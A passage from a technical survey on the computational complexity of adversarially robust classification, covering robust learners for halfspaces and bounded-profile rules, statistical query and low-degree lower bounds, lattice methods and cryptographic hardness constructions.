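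A learner that outputs a halfspace avoids the problem. Lange and colleagues report that, for Gaussian inputs, the best known algorithm of this kind took time d to a power of order 1/ε⁴ until 2026, when Tikhonov and Vasilyan lowered the exponent to order log(1/ε)/ε². *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) gives an algorithm whose output need not be a halfspace. It reaches error opt + O(ε) and a boundary volume of order r + ε in time d^Õ(1/ε²), the same running time as ordinary regression, where Õ(·) denotes an upper bound up to constant and logarithmic factors. The algorithm also works for a wider family of bell-shaped input distributions.

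The algorithm uses the fact that random perturbations are much easier to handle than adversarial ones. The local noise sensitivity of a point is the probability that Gaussian noise of size about r changes its label. The algorithm performs regression under two extra constraints: the average noise sensitivity is of order r + ε, and few points are isolated, meaning that noise nearly always changes their label. Both constraints are convex, so the optimisation remains tractable.

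The algorithm then thresholds the polynomial to get a classifier. A random threshold satisfies the bounds on error, noise sensitivity and isolation on average, but a single threshold may not satisfy all three. By Carathéodory's theorem, a weighted mixture of four thresholds can satisfy them on average. To turn this mixture into a fixed rule, the algorithm cuts space into four parallel slabs whose probabilities equal the weights and uses one threshold in each slab. Since this takes three cuts, the new boundaries add only order r to the boundary volume.

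Finally, a local corrector flips the label of every isolated point. If noise rarely changes the label at x, all disagreeing points near x are isolated, so x is robust after the correction. The structure of the resulting classifier lets a user check robustness at a given input with an efficient test, under the common conjecture that randomness gives algorithms no essential advantage (P = BPP). The test never accepts an input at which the classifier is fragile, even if an untrusted party trained the classifier, and it accepts most inputs if the training was honest.

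The corrector depends on the shape of halfspaces, whose points are never isolated. Suppose instead that the label is 1 between two parallel hyperplanes r/100 apart and 0 outside. Noise of size r nearly always pushes a point out of this band, so the corrector erases the band. When r is much larger than ε, this can add more error than the learner is allowed.

### Robust learning of every rule with profile K

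In November 2026, Lange and colleagues extended the result from halfspaces to all rules with profile K. Their algorithm outputs a classifier with error at most opt + ε and boundary volume O(Kr), where opt is now the smallest error of any rule with profile K. It takes time

d^Õ(K²/ε² + K⁴r²/ε⁴).

The natural approach would be to look for a polynomial that fits the labels and varies little within distance r of most inputs, but finding a polynomial's extreme values in a ball is intractable in general. The algorithm avoids this calculation by giving the polynomial one more variable. It learns a polynomial Q(x, a), where Q(x, 0) predicts the label and a is an offset. The slope in x may never exceed the slope in a:

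‖∇ₓQ‖₂ ≤ ∂Q/∂a.

This condition makes Q(x, r) an upper bound on every prediction within distance r of x. Along the straight line from (x, r) to (y, 0), where y is any point in that ball, the offset falls at speed 1 while x moves at speed at most 1. By the condition, Q loses at least as much from the falling offset as it gains from the movement in x, so Q(y, 0) ≤ Q(x, r). Similarly, Q(x, −r) is a lower bound. The extra coordinate therefore certifies a range for the predictions near x without a search for the extremes.

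The labels are 0 and 1, and the threshold is chosen at random between them. The classifier's label can change near x only if the threshold falls within the certified range. The average length of this range therefore bounds the boundary volume, and the algorithm requires this average to be of order Kr. All these conditions are convex in the coefficients of Q.

The labels give no direct information about an input's distance from the boundary, so it is not obvious that a suitable Q exists. Lange and colleagues construct one from the best rule f. An offset a moves f's boundary outwards by a if a is positive and inwards by |a| if it is negative. The range between offsets −r and r then has average length equal to f's boundary volume, which is at most Kr. The running time comes from two further steps, which turn this function into a polynomial.

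1. Averaging over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ makes the function smooth and adds an error of order Kσ, so σ can be about ε/K. Smoothing also makes the high-degree part shrink exponentially, by a factor of about e^(−σ²ℓ) beyond degree ℓ. A degree of about 1/σ² = K²/ε² is then enough for accuracy, up to logarithmic factors.
2. Cutting the function off at a finite degree slightly violates the slope condition. The algorithm controls only the average violation, whereas a certificate must hold throughout a ball. Passing from the average to the ball costs a factor exponential in r²/σ². The violation must be smaller than the inverse of this factor, which requires a degree of order r²/σ⁴ = K⁴r²/ε⁴.

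A final smoothing gives valid certificates around most inputs. The algorithm then combines three thresholds by cutting space into parallel strips, as in the method for halfspaces.

When Kr is at most of order ε, the first term dominates and the running time matches the lower bound for learning without robustness, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. At larger radii the second term dominates. Radii above 1/K can be ignored because the permitted boundary volume would exceed 1, so the exponent never exceeds order K²/ε⁴. The lower bound does not grow with r, and whether robustness at these larger radii requires more time remains open. If the goal is only to bound the share of inputs on which an adversary succeeds, choosing ε = Kr gives opt + O(Kr) in time d^Õ(1/r²).

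The following bounds from the paper allow any radius up to 1/K. The lower bounds do not require robustness.

| Class of rules | Profile K | Time for robust learning | Statistical query lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean balls | O(1) | d^Õ(1/ε⁴) | d^Ω(1/ε²) |
| Intersections of m halfspaces | O(√log m) | d^Õ(log m/ε⁴) | d^Ω(log m/log log m + 1/ε²) |
| Any Boolean function of m halfspaces | O(m) | d^Õ(m²/ε⁴) | d^Ω(m²/ε²) |
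| Convex sets | O(d^(1/4)) | d^Õ(√d/ε⁴) | 2^Ω(√d + log d/ε²) |

For convex sets the profile can grow with the dimension, and both bounds are exponential in √d. Part of this difficulty is information-theoretic, since learning convex sets to constant accuracy takes exponentially many examples even without noise.

Lange and colleagues state that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, proposed the method of adding a coordinate and the argument for dividing space between the thresholds. They used several models throughout the work and take responsibility for the results.

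### Competing with a smoothed benchmark

Because agnostic learning is so hard, researchers have looked for an easier goal that is still useful. In smoothed agnostic learning, the learner's error must be within ε of the best error any rule in the class achieves when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ shifts each input before the rule is applied. The learner's own error is measured without this noise. A rule whose accuracy depends on placing its boundary very precisely does badly under the noise, so the learner no longer has to match its noise-free accuracy.

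Diakonikolas and Kane (2026), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Smoothed Agnostic Learning*, proved the first substantial lower bounds for this problem. For halfspaces on Gaussian inputs, they show that the exponent of d must be at least of order 1/(σ + ε)² and at least of order log(1/ε). When σ is at least ε, the combined bound is

d^Ω(1/σ² + log(1/ε)).

The best known algorithm is again polynomial regression, which takes time d^(Õ(1/σ²)·log(1/ε)). For σ = 0.4 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the exponent is about 11 in the lower bound and about 29 for the algorithm, compared with 10,000 for ordinary agnostic learning.

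The proof uses the same duality as before, with a smoothed version of f in place of f. Smoothing blurs details narrower than σ, but polynomials of degree well below 1/σ² cannot capture even wider details, so they approximate the smoothed halfspace about as poorly as the original. This gives the first term. The second term comes from smoothing with a constant σ, which shrinks the degree-ℓ part of the halfspace only exponentially in ℓ, so reducing the remaining error to ε takes a degree of order log(1/ε).

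For Gaussian inputs, Diakonikolas and Kane also show that regression achieves the smoothed goal for every class of rules in time d^O(log(1/ε)/σ²), however many boundaries the rules have. The noise thus removes the need for a small boundary profile. But the guarantee covers only the accuracy of the learner's output, which may have a large boundary volume, as in ordinary regression.

### Why the exponential bound still stands

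For fixed K and ε, the algorithm of Lange and colleagues learns robust classifiers in time polynomial in d, while the hidden-subspace task takes exponentially many statistical queries. The two results concern different data. In the hidden-subspace task with m = 101, clusters of opposite classes are about 0.16 apart near the origin along each hidden direction and have a standard deviation of about 0.01. Roughly three quarters of the line near the origin is therefore almost empty, and the robust classifier's boundary lies in the empty parts. The algorithm's guarantee requires Gaussian inputs because it uses Gaussian averages to measure both the quality of the algorithm's polynomials and the boundary volume. Assuming a recently announced theorem about polynomial approximation, Lange and colleagues extend the guarantee to strongly log-concave distributions, but these have a single peak, so they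 exclude the hidden clusters too.

The hidden-subspace rules would be hard to learn even if the inputs were exactly Gaussian. With one hidden direction, the rule assigns each point on the line to the class with the nearest cluster. Near the origin, the label switches about 2√m/π times per unit length, so the rule's boundary profile is about 1.3√m. At constant ε, the complexity d^Õ(K²/ε²) has an exponent of order m, the same order as the number of moments on which the two classes match. When m is a power of d, as in the main theorem of Bubeck and colleagues, this complexity is exponential as well.

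The striped labels from the duality argument show the same dependence on K. A rule with profile K fits them perfectly if K is of order √ℓ, yet a statistical query algorithm cannot distinguish them from coin tosses unless its complexity reaches d to a power proportional to ℓ. The hardness therefore requires noise only when K stays fixed.

The two tasks also differ in the radius at which robustness is possible. With exactly Gaussian inputs and balanced classes, a learner can be robust only at small radii, where the known algorithm achieves robustness with almost no extra overhead. The hidden-subspace data allow a radius that grows with the dimension.

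## Algorithms that do not work by statistical queries

The lower bound for the hidden-subspace task covers every statistical query algorithm, but it does not directly apply to learners that look at individual examples. Nobody has proved that the task is hard for them. The evidence on this question comes from problems that are hard for statistical queries but easy for other algorithms, and from lower bounds in other restricted models.

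### Gaussian elimination and noise

Parities are the classic exception, since Gaussian elimination learns them easily although they are exponentially hard for statistical queries. But elimination works only if every label it uses is correct. If 1% of the labels are flipped at random, 50 labels are all correct about 60% of the time, so a learner with 50-bit strings can retry with fresh examples until a solution fits. With 1,000-bit strings, the chance that all 1,000 labels are correct is 1 in 23,000, or about 10⁻⁴⁶ if 10% of the labels are flipped. Researchers conjecture that learning parities with a constant rate of label noise takes far more than polynomial time, as *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (Błasiok, Lou and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

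Every efficient statistical query algorithm has a version that tolerates such noise, so the parity example left open the possibility that statistical query bounds correctly predict the limits of all noise-tolerant algorithms.

Bubeck and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they believed their distributions were hard for every efficient algorithm, although they could not prove it. At the time, the only problems known to be exponentially hard for statistical query algorithms but solvable in polynomial time involved linear equations over finite fields. Their task involves real numbers, so they argued that an efficient algorithm for it would be "a remarkable breakthrough in SQ theory".

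Bubeck and colleagues also considered nearest-neighbour classification, which does not use statistical queries. For a fixed input x, the j-th power of the squared distance to a training example y is a polynomial of degree 2j in y. This polynomial has the same average over each class whenever 2j is at most 2m − 1. With m = 101, the first 100 moments of the squared distance are therefore the same for both classes. The researchers take this as a sign that the method needs exponentially many examples.

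### Finding a hidden direction by lattice reduction

Two years later, an efficient algorithm appeared for a closely related problem with real-valued data. Diakonikolas and Kane and, independently, Zadik, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*, showed how to find a hidden direction v when the distribution along v is discrete. In the simplest case, every example has an integer coordinate along v, and the method has four steps:

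1. Draw d + 1 examples. Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions satisfy a linear relation c₁x₁ + … + c_{d+1}x_{d+1} = 0, and the learner can compute its coefficients.
2. Take the inner product of this relation with v. This gives c₁n₁ + … + c_{d+1}n_{d+1} = 0, where nᵢ = v·xᵢ. The learner does not know the nᵢ, but it knows that they are integers.
3. Search for small integers that satisfy this equation. The coefficients are essentially random real numbers, so a wrong set of small integers almost never satisfies it.
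4. Solve the linear equations v·xᵢ = nᵢ for v.

The third step uses the Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm from 1982. A lattice is the set of all integer combinations of some basis vectors, and LLL looks for a short vector in it. Here the squared length of an integer vector is the sum of its squared entries plus a huge multiple of (c₁n₁ + … + c_{d+1}n_{d+1})². A vector is then short only if its entries are small and it nearly satisfies the equation. Finding the shortest vector is hard in general, but LLL quickly finds one that is at most about 2^(d/2) times as long.

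This exponential factor determines how much noise the method tolerates. If the coordinates along v are only within ε of integers, the true nᵢ satisfy the equation only up to an error of about ε. LLL may return a vector with entries as large as 2^(O(d)), and there are 2^(O(d²)) such vectors. Some wrong ones satisfy the equation by chance to within 2^(−Ω(d²)), so ε must be smaller than that. Diakonikolas and Kane improve on this by drawing 2d examples, which satisfy d independent relations. A wrong vector satisfies all d relations to within ε with probability about εᵈ instead of ε, so the method now tolerates noise of 2^(−Cd) for a large enough constant C.

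Their theorem also covers distributions on any p known points, which need not be integers. The algorithm still uses 2d examples and runs in time polynomial in d and p, but the noise must be below 2 to the power −Cdp².

Zadik and colleagues give an algorithm for the case where the values along v lie exactly on an evenly spaced grid. It needs only d + 1 examples, and they prove that no method can recover v exactly from d − 1. This case includes data whose values along v are +1 and −1, which is class 0 of the robust-learning task with m = 2, one hidden direction and no blur. Earlier efficient algorithms for such data used about d² examples, and lower bounds in two other restricted models had suggested that this many were necessary.

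In 2021, none of this contradicted a statistical query bound, because the bound then known was vacuous for discrete distributions. The 2024 theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues covers them. It shows that for p quadrature points without blur, where p is a small power of d, a statistical query algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or an exponentially small tolerance. Lattice reduction finds the direction in polynomial time in the same setting. Exponential hardness for statistical queries therefore does not imply hardness for all algorithms, even on real-valued data.

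### Why the blur matters

In the robust-learning task, the blur has variance 1/m², so a hidden coordinate typically misses the centre of its cluster by about 1/m. The main theorem sets m = d^γ, which makes the blur inverse-polynomial in d. The 2021 lattice theorems require exponentially small noise, so they do not apply to this task. At d = 10⁶ and m = 101, the blur is about 0.01, while an exponentially small noise level such as 2^(−d) is below 10^(−300,000). Zadik and colleagues say the same of pancakes with non-negligible thickness and expect their algorithm to break down there.

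For example, suppose the values along v are ±1 with a blur of 0.01, and the relation is scaled so that the squares of its coefficients add up to 1. The true signs satisfy the equation to within about 0.01, but so do about 1% of all 2^(d+1) possible sign patterns. With 2d examples and d relations, only the true pattern fits, so the data determine the answer. LLL still can't isolate the true pattern, because it may return exponentially longer vectors, and vast numbers of those fit just as well.

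This explains why one method fails, but it does not prove that every lattice method must fail. For some kinds of pancakes, cryptography provides stronger evidence of hardness. Without the blur, lattice reduction would probably solve the robust-learning task too, because each hidden direction gives its own set of integer solutions. However, the published theorems cover only one hidden direction.

### Low-degree polynomials

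A low-degree test computes a polynomial of degree at most D in the coordinates of all n examples. Unlike a statistical query, it can combine coordinates from different examples. Its advantage is the difference between its average on data with a hidden structure and its average on Gaussian data, divided by its standard deviation on Gaussian data. Evaluating such a polynomial takes (nd)^{O(D)} time. Polynomials of roughly logarithmic degree can carry out most spectral methods, so many researchers treat a small advantage at slightly higher degrees as evidence that no efficient algorithm exists.

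For hidden directions, the calculation extends the one for pairwise correlations. Let A match q moments. If there were no limit on the degree, the square of the best advantage would be the average of (1 + χ(Pᵤ, Pᵥ))ⁿ − 1 over two random directions u and v. The degree limit removes most of the terms in this power, because each example that takes part in a term contributes a degree of at least q + 1. The remaining overlaps are small, and the squared advantage is at most

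exp(n·χ²(A)·(D/d)^((q+1)/2)) − 1,

provided D is well below d. For the five pancakes of thickness 0.1 in 10,000 dimensions, with q = 9 and D = 100, a billion examples give an advantage of at most 0.6. In general, low-degree tests need nearly d^((q+1)/2) examples, about the number at which the spectral method starts to work.

The robust-learning task is even harder for such tests. Each class matches at least 2m − 1 Gaussian moments, and the examples are independent for a fixed subspace. Any polynomial of total degree at most 2m − 1 in all the examples therefore has exactly the same average on them as on Gaussian data, however many examples there are. When m is a power of d, 2m − 1 is far above log d.

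Brennan, Bresler and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Query Algorithms and Low-Degree Tests Are Almost Equivalent*, explain why the two methods give such similar answers. Their theorem has a parameter ℓ, an even number, and a condition they call niceness. Roughly, no function of ℓ examples that has a high degree in every one of them may detect the hidden structure. Under this condition they prove a statement in each direction:

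- If a statistical query algorithm succeeds with far fewer than 2^(ℓ/2) queries, at the accuracy that n/3 examples allow, then some polynomial of degree at most ℓ² in 4nℓ examples has an advantage above 1.
- If a polynomial of degree ℓ in n examples has an advantage above 1, then for some n′ ≤ n the statistical dimension is at most (2n/n′) to a multiple of ℓ. The statistical dimension is the quantity from which proofs derive their lower bounds on the number of queries.

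The converse thus limits what the standard proof can show, but it does not supply a statistical query algorithm. Planted clique in its usual form, where the learner sees a single graph, is not nice. A single query can solve it by checking whether the graph contains a large clique, although low-degree polynomials fail. Adding independent noise to every coordinate makes most problems nice.

In 2018, Samuel Hopkins turned the low-degree heuristic into a precise conjecture about data with noise added at a constant rate. For Gaussian data, adding this noise means replacing each example x with √(1 − s²)·x + s·z, where z is a fresh standard Gaussian vector and s is a constant. The blur in the robust-learning task is the same operation with s = 1/m, which is not constant when m grows with d.

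Constant noise would make the classes nearly indistinguishable. It multiplies the Hermite coefficient of order i by (1 − s²)^(i/2), and apart from the constant term, all coefficients below order 2m are zero. For m = 101, k = 2,000 and s = 1/2, the total variation distance between the classes falls below 10⁻¹⁰, so even a learner who knows the subspace cannot separate them. Therefore, even if the conjecture had been true, it would not have implied that the robust-learning task is hard.

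### Sum-of-squares programs and threshold tests

The sum-of-squares method replaces the search for v with a convex optimisation problem. At degree D, the unknowns stand for all products of up to D coordinates of v. The constraints are conditions that a true v would satisfy, such as the projections of the examples onto v having roughly the moments of A. If the problem has no solution, the data contain no such direction.

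In 2024, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that these programs fail to rule out a hidden direction even when the data are purely Gaussian. Their theorem assumes that A matches q moments, where q is at most a fixed power of log d, and satisfies mild conditions on its other moments. With fewer than d^((1−ε)(q+1)/2) examples, every program of degree well below √(ε·log d/log log d) still finds a consistent solution with high probability. The spectral method shows that this bound on the number of examples is nearly the best possible. The bound on the degree is weaker, since it only rules out running times up to slightly above polynomial, whereas the statistical query bound is exponential.

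If A matches d^γ moments, the mild conditions hold automatically, since they concern only polynomials of lower degree. The theorem therefore implies that these programs fail with any polynomial number of examples when there is a single hidden direction and A matches as many moments as in the robust-learning task. The theorem does not cover many hidden directions at once.

Threshold tests address a weakness in the definition of advantage. A polynomial may have a huge standard deviation because of a few extreme values and still separate the two cases nearly every time. A polynomial threshold test therefore uses only the polynomial's sign. *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* gives the first substantial lower bound for such tests. Suppose A matches an even number q of moments, and there are fewer than d^((1/4−c)q) examples for some constant c between 0 and 1/4. Suppose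 also that q and the degree of the polynomial are both below a certain small power of d. Then the probability of a positive value differs by at most 0.11 between Gaussian data and data with a random hidden direction. If both cases are equally likely, the test is right at most 55.5% of the time.

The exponent here is about q/4, compared with about q/2 in the statistical query and low-degree bounds. The same paper shows that this difference is real by constructing a distribution A for which a threshold test of degree about log d succeeds with roughly d^(q/4) examples, far fewer than those two bounds predict. The predicted number of examples is therefore wrong for some hidden directions, even for polynomial tests.

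The threshold bound also holds when A is discrete, a case in which lattice reduction succeeds with 2d examples. All of these bounds rely on matching moments, and none of the models includes lattice reduction, so agreement among the bounds is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent arguments.

### Noise-tolerant counterexamples

Until 2025, researchers could still argue that low-degree predictions failed only on problems that lacked the noise or the symmetry required by Hopkins's conjecture. In the conjecture's graph version, the learner sees a graph on N vertices and must decide whether it contains a hidden structure or is uniformly random. The distribution of the hidden structure must stay the same under every relabelling of the vertices, and noise replaces a constant fraction of the edges with random bits.

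In *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) disproved the version of the low-degree conjecture that links higher degrees to longer running times. They hid the values of a random polynomial in a graph and recovered them with a decoding algorithm for error-correcting codes. Tests of degree up to nearly N have no advantage on this problem, but the algorithm takes only N^O(log N) time. It takes more than polynomial time because it must search for about log N special vertices.

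Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, removed the search and thereby disproved the polynomial-time version. Each vertex has a hidden point, and a fixed list of low-degree polynomials, evaluated there modulo 2, gives the vertex a vector of bits. A random bilinear form of two such vectors determines whether their vertices share an edge. Any set of up to about (log N)² edges is uniformly random, and variants of the construction raise this power, so low-degree tests see nothing. A simple rank calculation still detects the structure:

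1. Choose a set of anchor vertices, whose number is proportional to log N, and √N other vertices. Each of the others gives a column of bits that records its edges to the anchors.
2. Extend every column by the products of its bits, up to a certain number of factors, and compute the rank of the resulting matrix modulo 2.
3. In a random graph, the extended columns are almost certainly independent. In a structured graph, every entry is a low-degree polynomial in the vertex's hidden point. These polynomials form a space of small dimension, so the columns are dependent.

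The test still works under a low constant rate of noise. Because a column has only about log N original bits, noise leaves it unchanged with probability N to a small negative power, and enough columns remain intact to keep the rank too low. The test takes time proportional to N², the size of the input. Mao also adapts the construction to Gaussian data by using the bits as the signs of Gaussian numbers.

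Other counterexamples are also robust to noise but lack one of Hopkins's conditions. Błasiok and colleagues construct systems of parity equations that are not symmetric. Each equation involves few unknowns, and a third of the right-hand sides are wrong. Low-degree and sum-of-squares bounds suggest that detecting the hidden solution takes exponential time, but a decoder for error-correcting codes detects it in time polynomial in the number of equations.

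*Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) gives an example that does not use codes. In the reference distribution, each example is a standard Gaussian vector multiplied by a random Gaussian number. In the alternative, a small share of the examples, at least an inverse power of d, lies on an unknown line. The two distributions agree on all moments up to an order of about √(log d/log log d), but a learner can tell them apart by looking for two examples that point in nearly the same or opposite directions. Jia and Vijayaraghavan conjecture that the problem is hard for efficient statistical query algorithms as well as low-degree ones, since a query cannot compare two examples. If they are right, a noise-tolerant algorithm would succeed where efficient statistical query algorithms fail.

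Low-degree predictions have some rigorous support, but it is narrow. *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* (Hsieh, Kane and colleagues, 2026) considers distributions on N bits that stay the same under every reordering of the bits. If low-degree tests have a vanishing advantage up to a degree of order log N, then no algorithm of any kind can distinguish the data from uniform bits after constant noise is added. For Gaussian data, the paper rules out only particular statistics, such as symmetric polynomials of slightly less than logarithmic degree. The survey *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) suggests reading some low-degree thresholds as "robust" computational thresholds, which may matter more in practice than the true ones. Mao's test makes this reading harder to defend in general, because the test is robust.

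None of these algorithms is known to work on blurred hidden subspaces. Mao's test needs short blocks of data that contain no noise, but the blur shifts every example along every hidden direction. The method of Jia and Vijayaraghavan works because many examples lie on a single line. A pancake lies close to a hyperplane of dimension d − 1, so a learner would need about d examples from the same pancake to detect any dependence among them. Of the five pancakes in 10,000 dimensions, the largest holds 8/15 of the data, so the probability that 10,000 random examples all come from it is about 10⁻²⁷³⁰.

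## Hardness from cryptographic and complexity assumptions

An encryption scheme has to resist every efficient attack. Cryptographers can't prove such resistance outright, so they show that breaking the scheme would also solve some problem that has withstood decades of attempts, and they assume that this problem is hard. The same approach gives robust-learning tasks that are hard for all efficient algorithms, including those outside the statistical query model, as long as the assumption holds.

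### Random strings and generator outputs

A pseudorandom generator is an efficient program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one. Bubeck and colleagues turned this property into a classification task. Class 0 contains random d-bit strings, and class 1 contains the outputs of a generator that stretches d/2 bits into d. An efficient classifier that did noticeably better than guessing, even on unaltered strings, would break the generator.

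A robust classifier still exists as a mathematical function, because the outputs are rare. When d = 1,000, there are at most 2⁵⁰⁰ outputs, and fewer than 2⁴⁶⁹ strings differ from any given output in at most 100 places. So fewer than 2⁹⁶⁹ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, less than one in two billion, are this close to some output. The rest differ from every output in more than 100 places, which puts them at Euclidean distance more than 10 from all outputs. A classifier that assigns an input to class 1 exactly when it lies within distance 5 of an output is therefore robust at radius 5, while a typical string has a Euclidean norm of about 22. The same argument gives a radius proportional to √d in general. But computing this classifier by brute force means searching through up to 2⁵⁰⁰ outputs.

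### A trapdoor, its flaw and the repair

Knowing everything about this generator does not help, so the task illustrates the reworded first explanation, that no efficiently computable robust classifier exists. To build a task where such a classifier exists but is hard to find, Bubeck and colleagues needed a generator with a trapdoor, a secret key that makes its outputs easy to recognise. They chose the Blum–Blum–Shub generator from 1986. Its key is a pair of large primes, p and q, that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. The generator works modulo N = pq, keeping only remainders on division by N.

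A square modulo N that shares no factor with N has exactly one square root that is also a square modulo N. The generator uses the seed to choose a starting square, repeatedly takes this root, and outputs 1 for each odd result and 0 for each even one. With p = 7 and q = 11, N is 77. Starting from 4, the successive roots are 9, 25, 16 and 4, because 9² = 81 leaves remainder 4, 25² = 625 leaves remainder 9, and so on, so the output begins 1, 1, 0, 0.

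Each string in class 1 is a seed followed by the generator's output, and class 0 consists of random strings of the same length. Anyone who knows the factors p and q of N can take the roots quickly, recompute the output from the seed and compare. The class 1 strings look random to anyone who knows only N, under the quadratic residuosity assumption that no efficient algorithm can tell squares modulo N from certain non-squares without the factors of N. The assumption fails for large quantum computers, which could factor N.

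The task has one pair of classes for each N. If N has n bits, there are at most 2ⁿ pairs, so robust ERM needs a number of examples proportional to n. Bubeck and colleagues then added the label-revealing coordinate to make ordinary learning easy.

The trapdoor classifier has a flaw, which Akshay Degwekar and Vinod Vaikuntanathan reported to Bubeck and colleagues. The classifier reads the seed from the input, where the adversary can alter it. If the adversary flips even one bit of the seed, the recomputation starts from a different number and its results no longer match the string. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) explain in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* that the classifier can undo a constant number of flips by trying every possible correction, but that the number of corrections grows exponentially with the number of flips. For ten flips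 in a 2,000-bit seed, there are more than 10²⁶ possible corrections. It is an open question in number theory whether the factors of N allow efficient recognition when more bits are wrong.

Encoding every string in both classes with an error-correcting code makes the construction robust, because a decoder can recover the original string even if an adversary flips a constant fraction of the bits. The classifier decodes its input and then uses the trapdoor. The task remains hard because anyone can apply the code, so an algorithm that separates the encoded classes could be used to separate the original ones.

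Suppose the encoded strings have d bits and the decoder corrects d/8 flips. An adversary who may change the coordinates to any real numbers must move a coordinate by at least 1/2 before rounding gives the wrong bit. Each flip therefore adds at least 1/4 to the squared length of the change, and the classifier is robust at Euclidean radii up to √(d/32), about 0.18√d. In the conference version, Bubeck and colleagues acknowledge the flaw and refer to this repair.

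### Three results on hard classification tasks

Degwekar and colleagues also constructed new tasks from different assumptions. Their simplest task has no efficient robust classifier, and the proof needs no cryptographic assumption. Let g assign a bit to every n-bit string. Class 0 consists of encodings of (x, g(x)) for random x, and class 1 of encodings of (x, 1 − g(x)), each preceded by a bit that reveals the class. Once the adversary erases that bit, a classifier must determine g(x). If g is random, no efficient program can determine g(x) much better than guessing, because there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ such functions and far fewer programs of polynomial length. A classifier with unlimited time can decode the string and look up g(x), so it withstands d/8 flips.

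Producing labelled examples for this task is as hard as computing g. Degwekar and colleagues avoid this drawback with a one-way permutation f, a rearrangement of the strings that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. The examples then encode f(x) together with a bit that is easy to compute from x but hard to predict from f(x).

To get a task where an efficient robust classifier exists but is hard to learn, they replace g with a pseudorandom function F that has a secret n-bit key. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish F from a random function, even after seeing many of its values. The key gives an efficient classifier that again withstands d/8 flips, but a learner without the key has to predict F(x) for an x it has never seen. Pseudorandom functions exist if one-way functions do, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. The existence of one-way functions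 is the weakest assumption commonly used in cryptography, and much weaker than quadratic residuosity.

In this second task, as in the hidden-subspace task, only the extra bit makes ordinary learning easy. The third result does not rely on such a bit. Class 0 consists of the codewords of a random linear code, which are the solutions of a set of parity equations, and class 1 contains the same codewords with every bit flipped. From enough examples, the learner can find the equations by Gaussian elimination, then classify new strings and generate new examples of both classes. The adversary only has to flip a few random bits to make telling the classes apart amount to learning parity with noise, with a noise rate of order 1/√n instead of a constant.

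The efficient robust classifier for this task uses secret parity checks that each involve very few bits. For n = 3,600, the strings have 8n = 28,800 bits, and the trapdoor consists of 3,600 checks on 19 bits each. Every codeword passes all of them. With overwhelming probability, no bit appears in more than 19 checks, so an adversary who flips 60 bits can change the result of at most 60 × 19 = 1,140 checks. A string from class 1 fails every check before the attack, because 19 is odd, and still fails at least 2,460 afterward. Counting the failed checks therefore gives the right class. The examples reveal the code but not these checks, because the construction adds random combinations of other parity equations to them.

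In general, this classifier withstands about √n flips, far fewer than the d/8 flips for the encoded tasks. A similar construction uses learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving noisy linear equations modulo a number q. Its efficient classifier withstands changes of up to q/(4d) in each coordinate, while an inefficient one could withstand changes proportional to q.

### Cryptography from hard tasks

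Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose that a task has a robust classifier and that an efficient program can sample both classes. Suppose also that a single efficient adversary can alter inputs so that no efficient learner produces a classifier that labels them much better than chance. The altered inputs from the two classes then follow distributions that are far apart, since the robust classifier separates them, but no efficient algorithm can distinguish them. By a known theorem, any such pair of distributions yields a one-way function, and hence secret-key encryption.

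If the learner can also generate fresh examples of both classes, the task resembles public-key encryption. To encrypt a bit, the sender draws an example from the corresponding class and lets the adversary alter it. The robust classifier is the private key that decrypts the message. A working scheme would also need a way to create tasks together with their robust classifiers, which may be impossible for naturally occurring tasks.

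Degwekar and colleagues would be very surprised if classifying photographs led to public-key encryption, or even to one-way functions. They therefore suggest, optimistically, that whenever a natural task has a robust classifier, an efficient learning algorithm exists but hasn't been found yet. This is the fourth explanation listed by Bubeck and colleagues. But the converse, which derives cryptography from hard learning tasks, requires a single adversary that works against every learner. Degwekar and colleagues do not know whether one-way functions follow if the adversary can tailor its attack to the classifier, as attacks on neural networks do. Image classification could therefore be hard against such adversaries without producing any cryptography.

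The converse does apply to the hidden-subspace task, because an efficient program can sample its classes and the same adversary, which erases the label-revealing coordinate, works against every learner. A proof that this task is hard for all efficient algorithms would therefore prove that one-way functions exist, and hence that P ≠ NP. This is why the only unconditional lower bounds for the task concern restricted models such as statistical queries.

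### Continuous learning with errors

Evidence for the hardness of hidden directions in Gaussian data comes from lattices. *Continuous LWE* replaces the modular vectors in LWE with Gaussian ones. The learner receives standard Gaussian vectors y in d dimensions, each with a number

z = γ·(w·y) + noise (mod 1),

where w is a hidden direction, γ sets the scale, and the noise has a width β below 1. The learner must find w, or at least tell these data from data in which z is random. If the learner keeps only the examples with z close to 0, the vectors y form parallel pancakes along w. The pancakes are about 1/γ apart and have a thickness of about β/γ.

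The main theorem applies when γ is at least 2√d and γ/β is at most polynomial in d. An efficient algorithm for this problem would give an efficient quantum algorithm for two standard lattice problems: estimating the length of the shortest nonzero vector and finding d independent short vectors, both to within a polynomial factor. Tiegel notes that all known algorithms that achieve polynomial factors, including quantum ones, take exponential time.

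The proof starts with a point u + w, where u is an unknown point of a lattice and w is a small offset, and tries to find u. A second lattice, called the dual, consists of all vectors whose inner product with every point of the first lattice is an integer. For a random vector y from the dual,

y·(u + w) = y·w (mod 1),

because y·u is an integer. The left side can be computed, so each y gives one example with hidden direction w, after the addition of a little Gaussian noise. An algorithm that finds w thus finds the nearest lattice point. A quantum procedure uses this ability to produce shorter vectors of the dual lattice, and repeating the process leads to very short ones. The argument works for every lattice, so if even some lattices are hard, the hidden-direction problem is hard for randomly drawn data.

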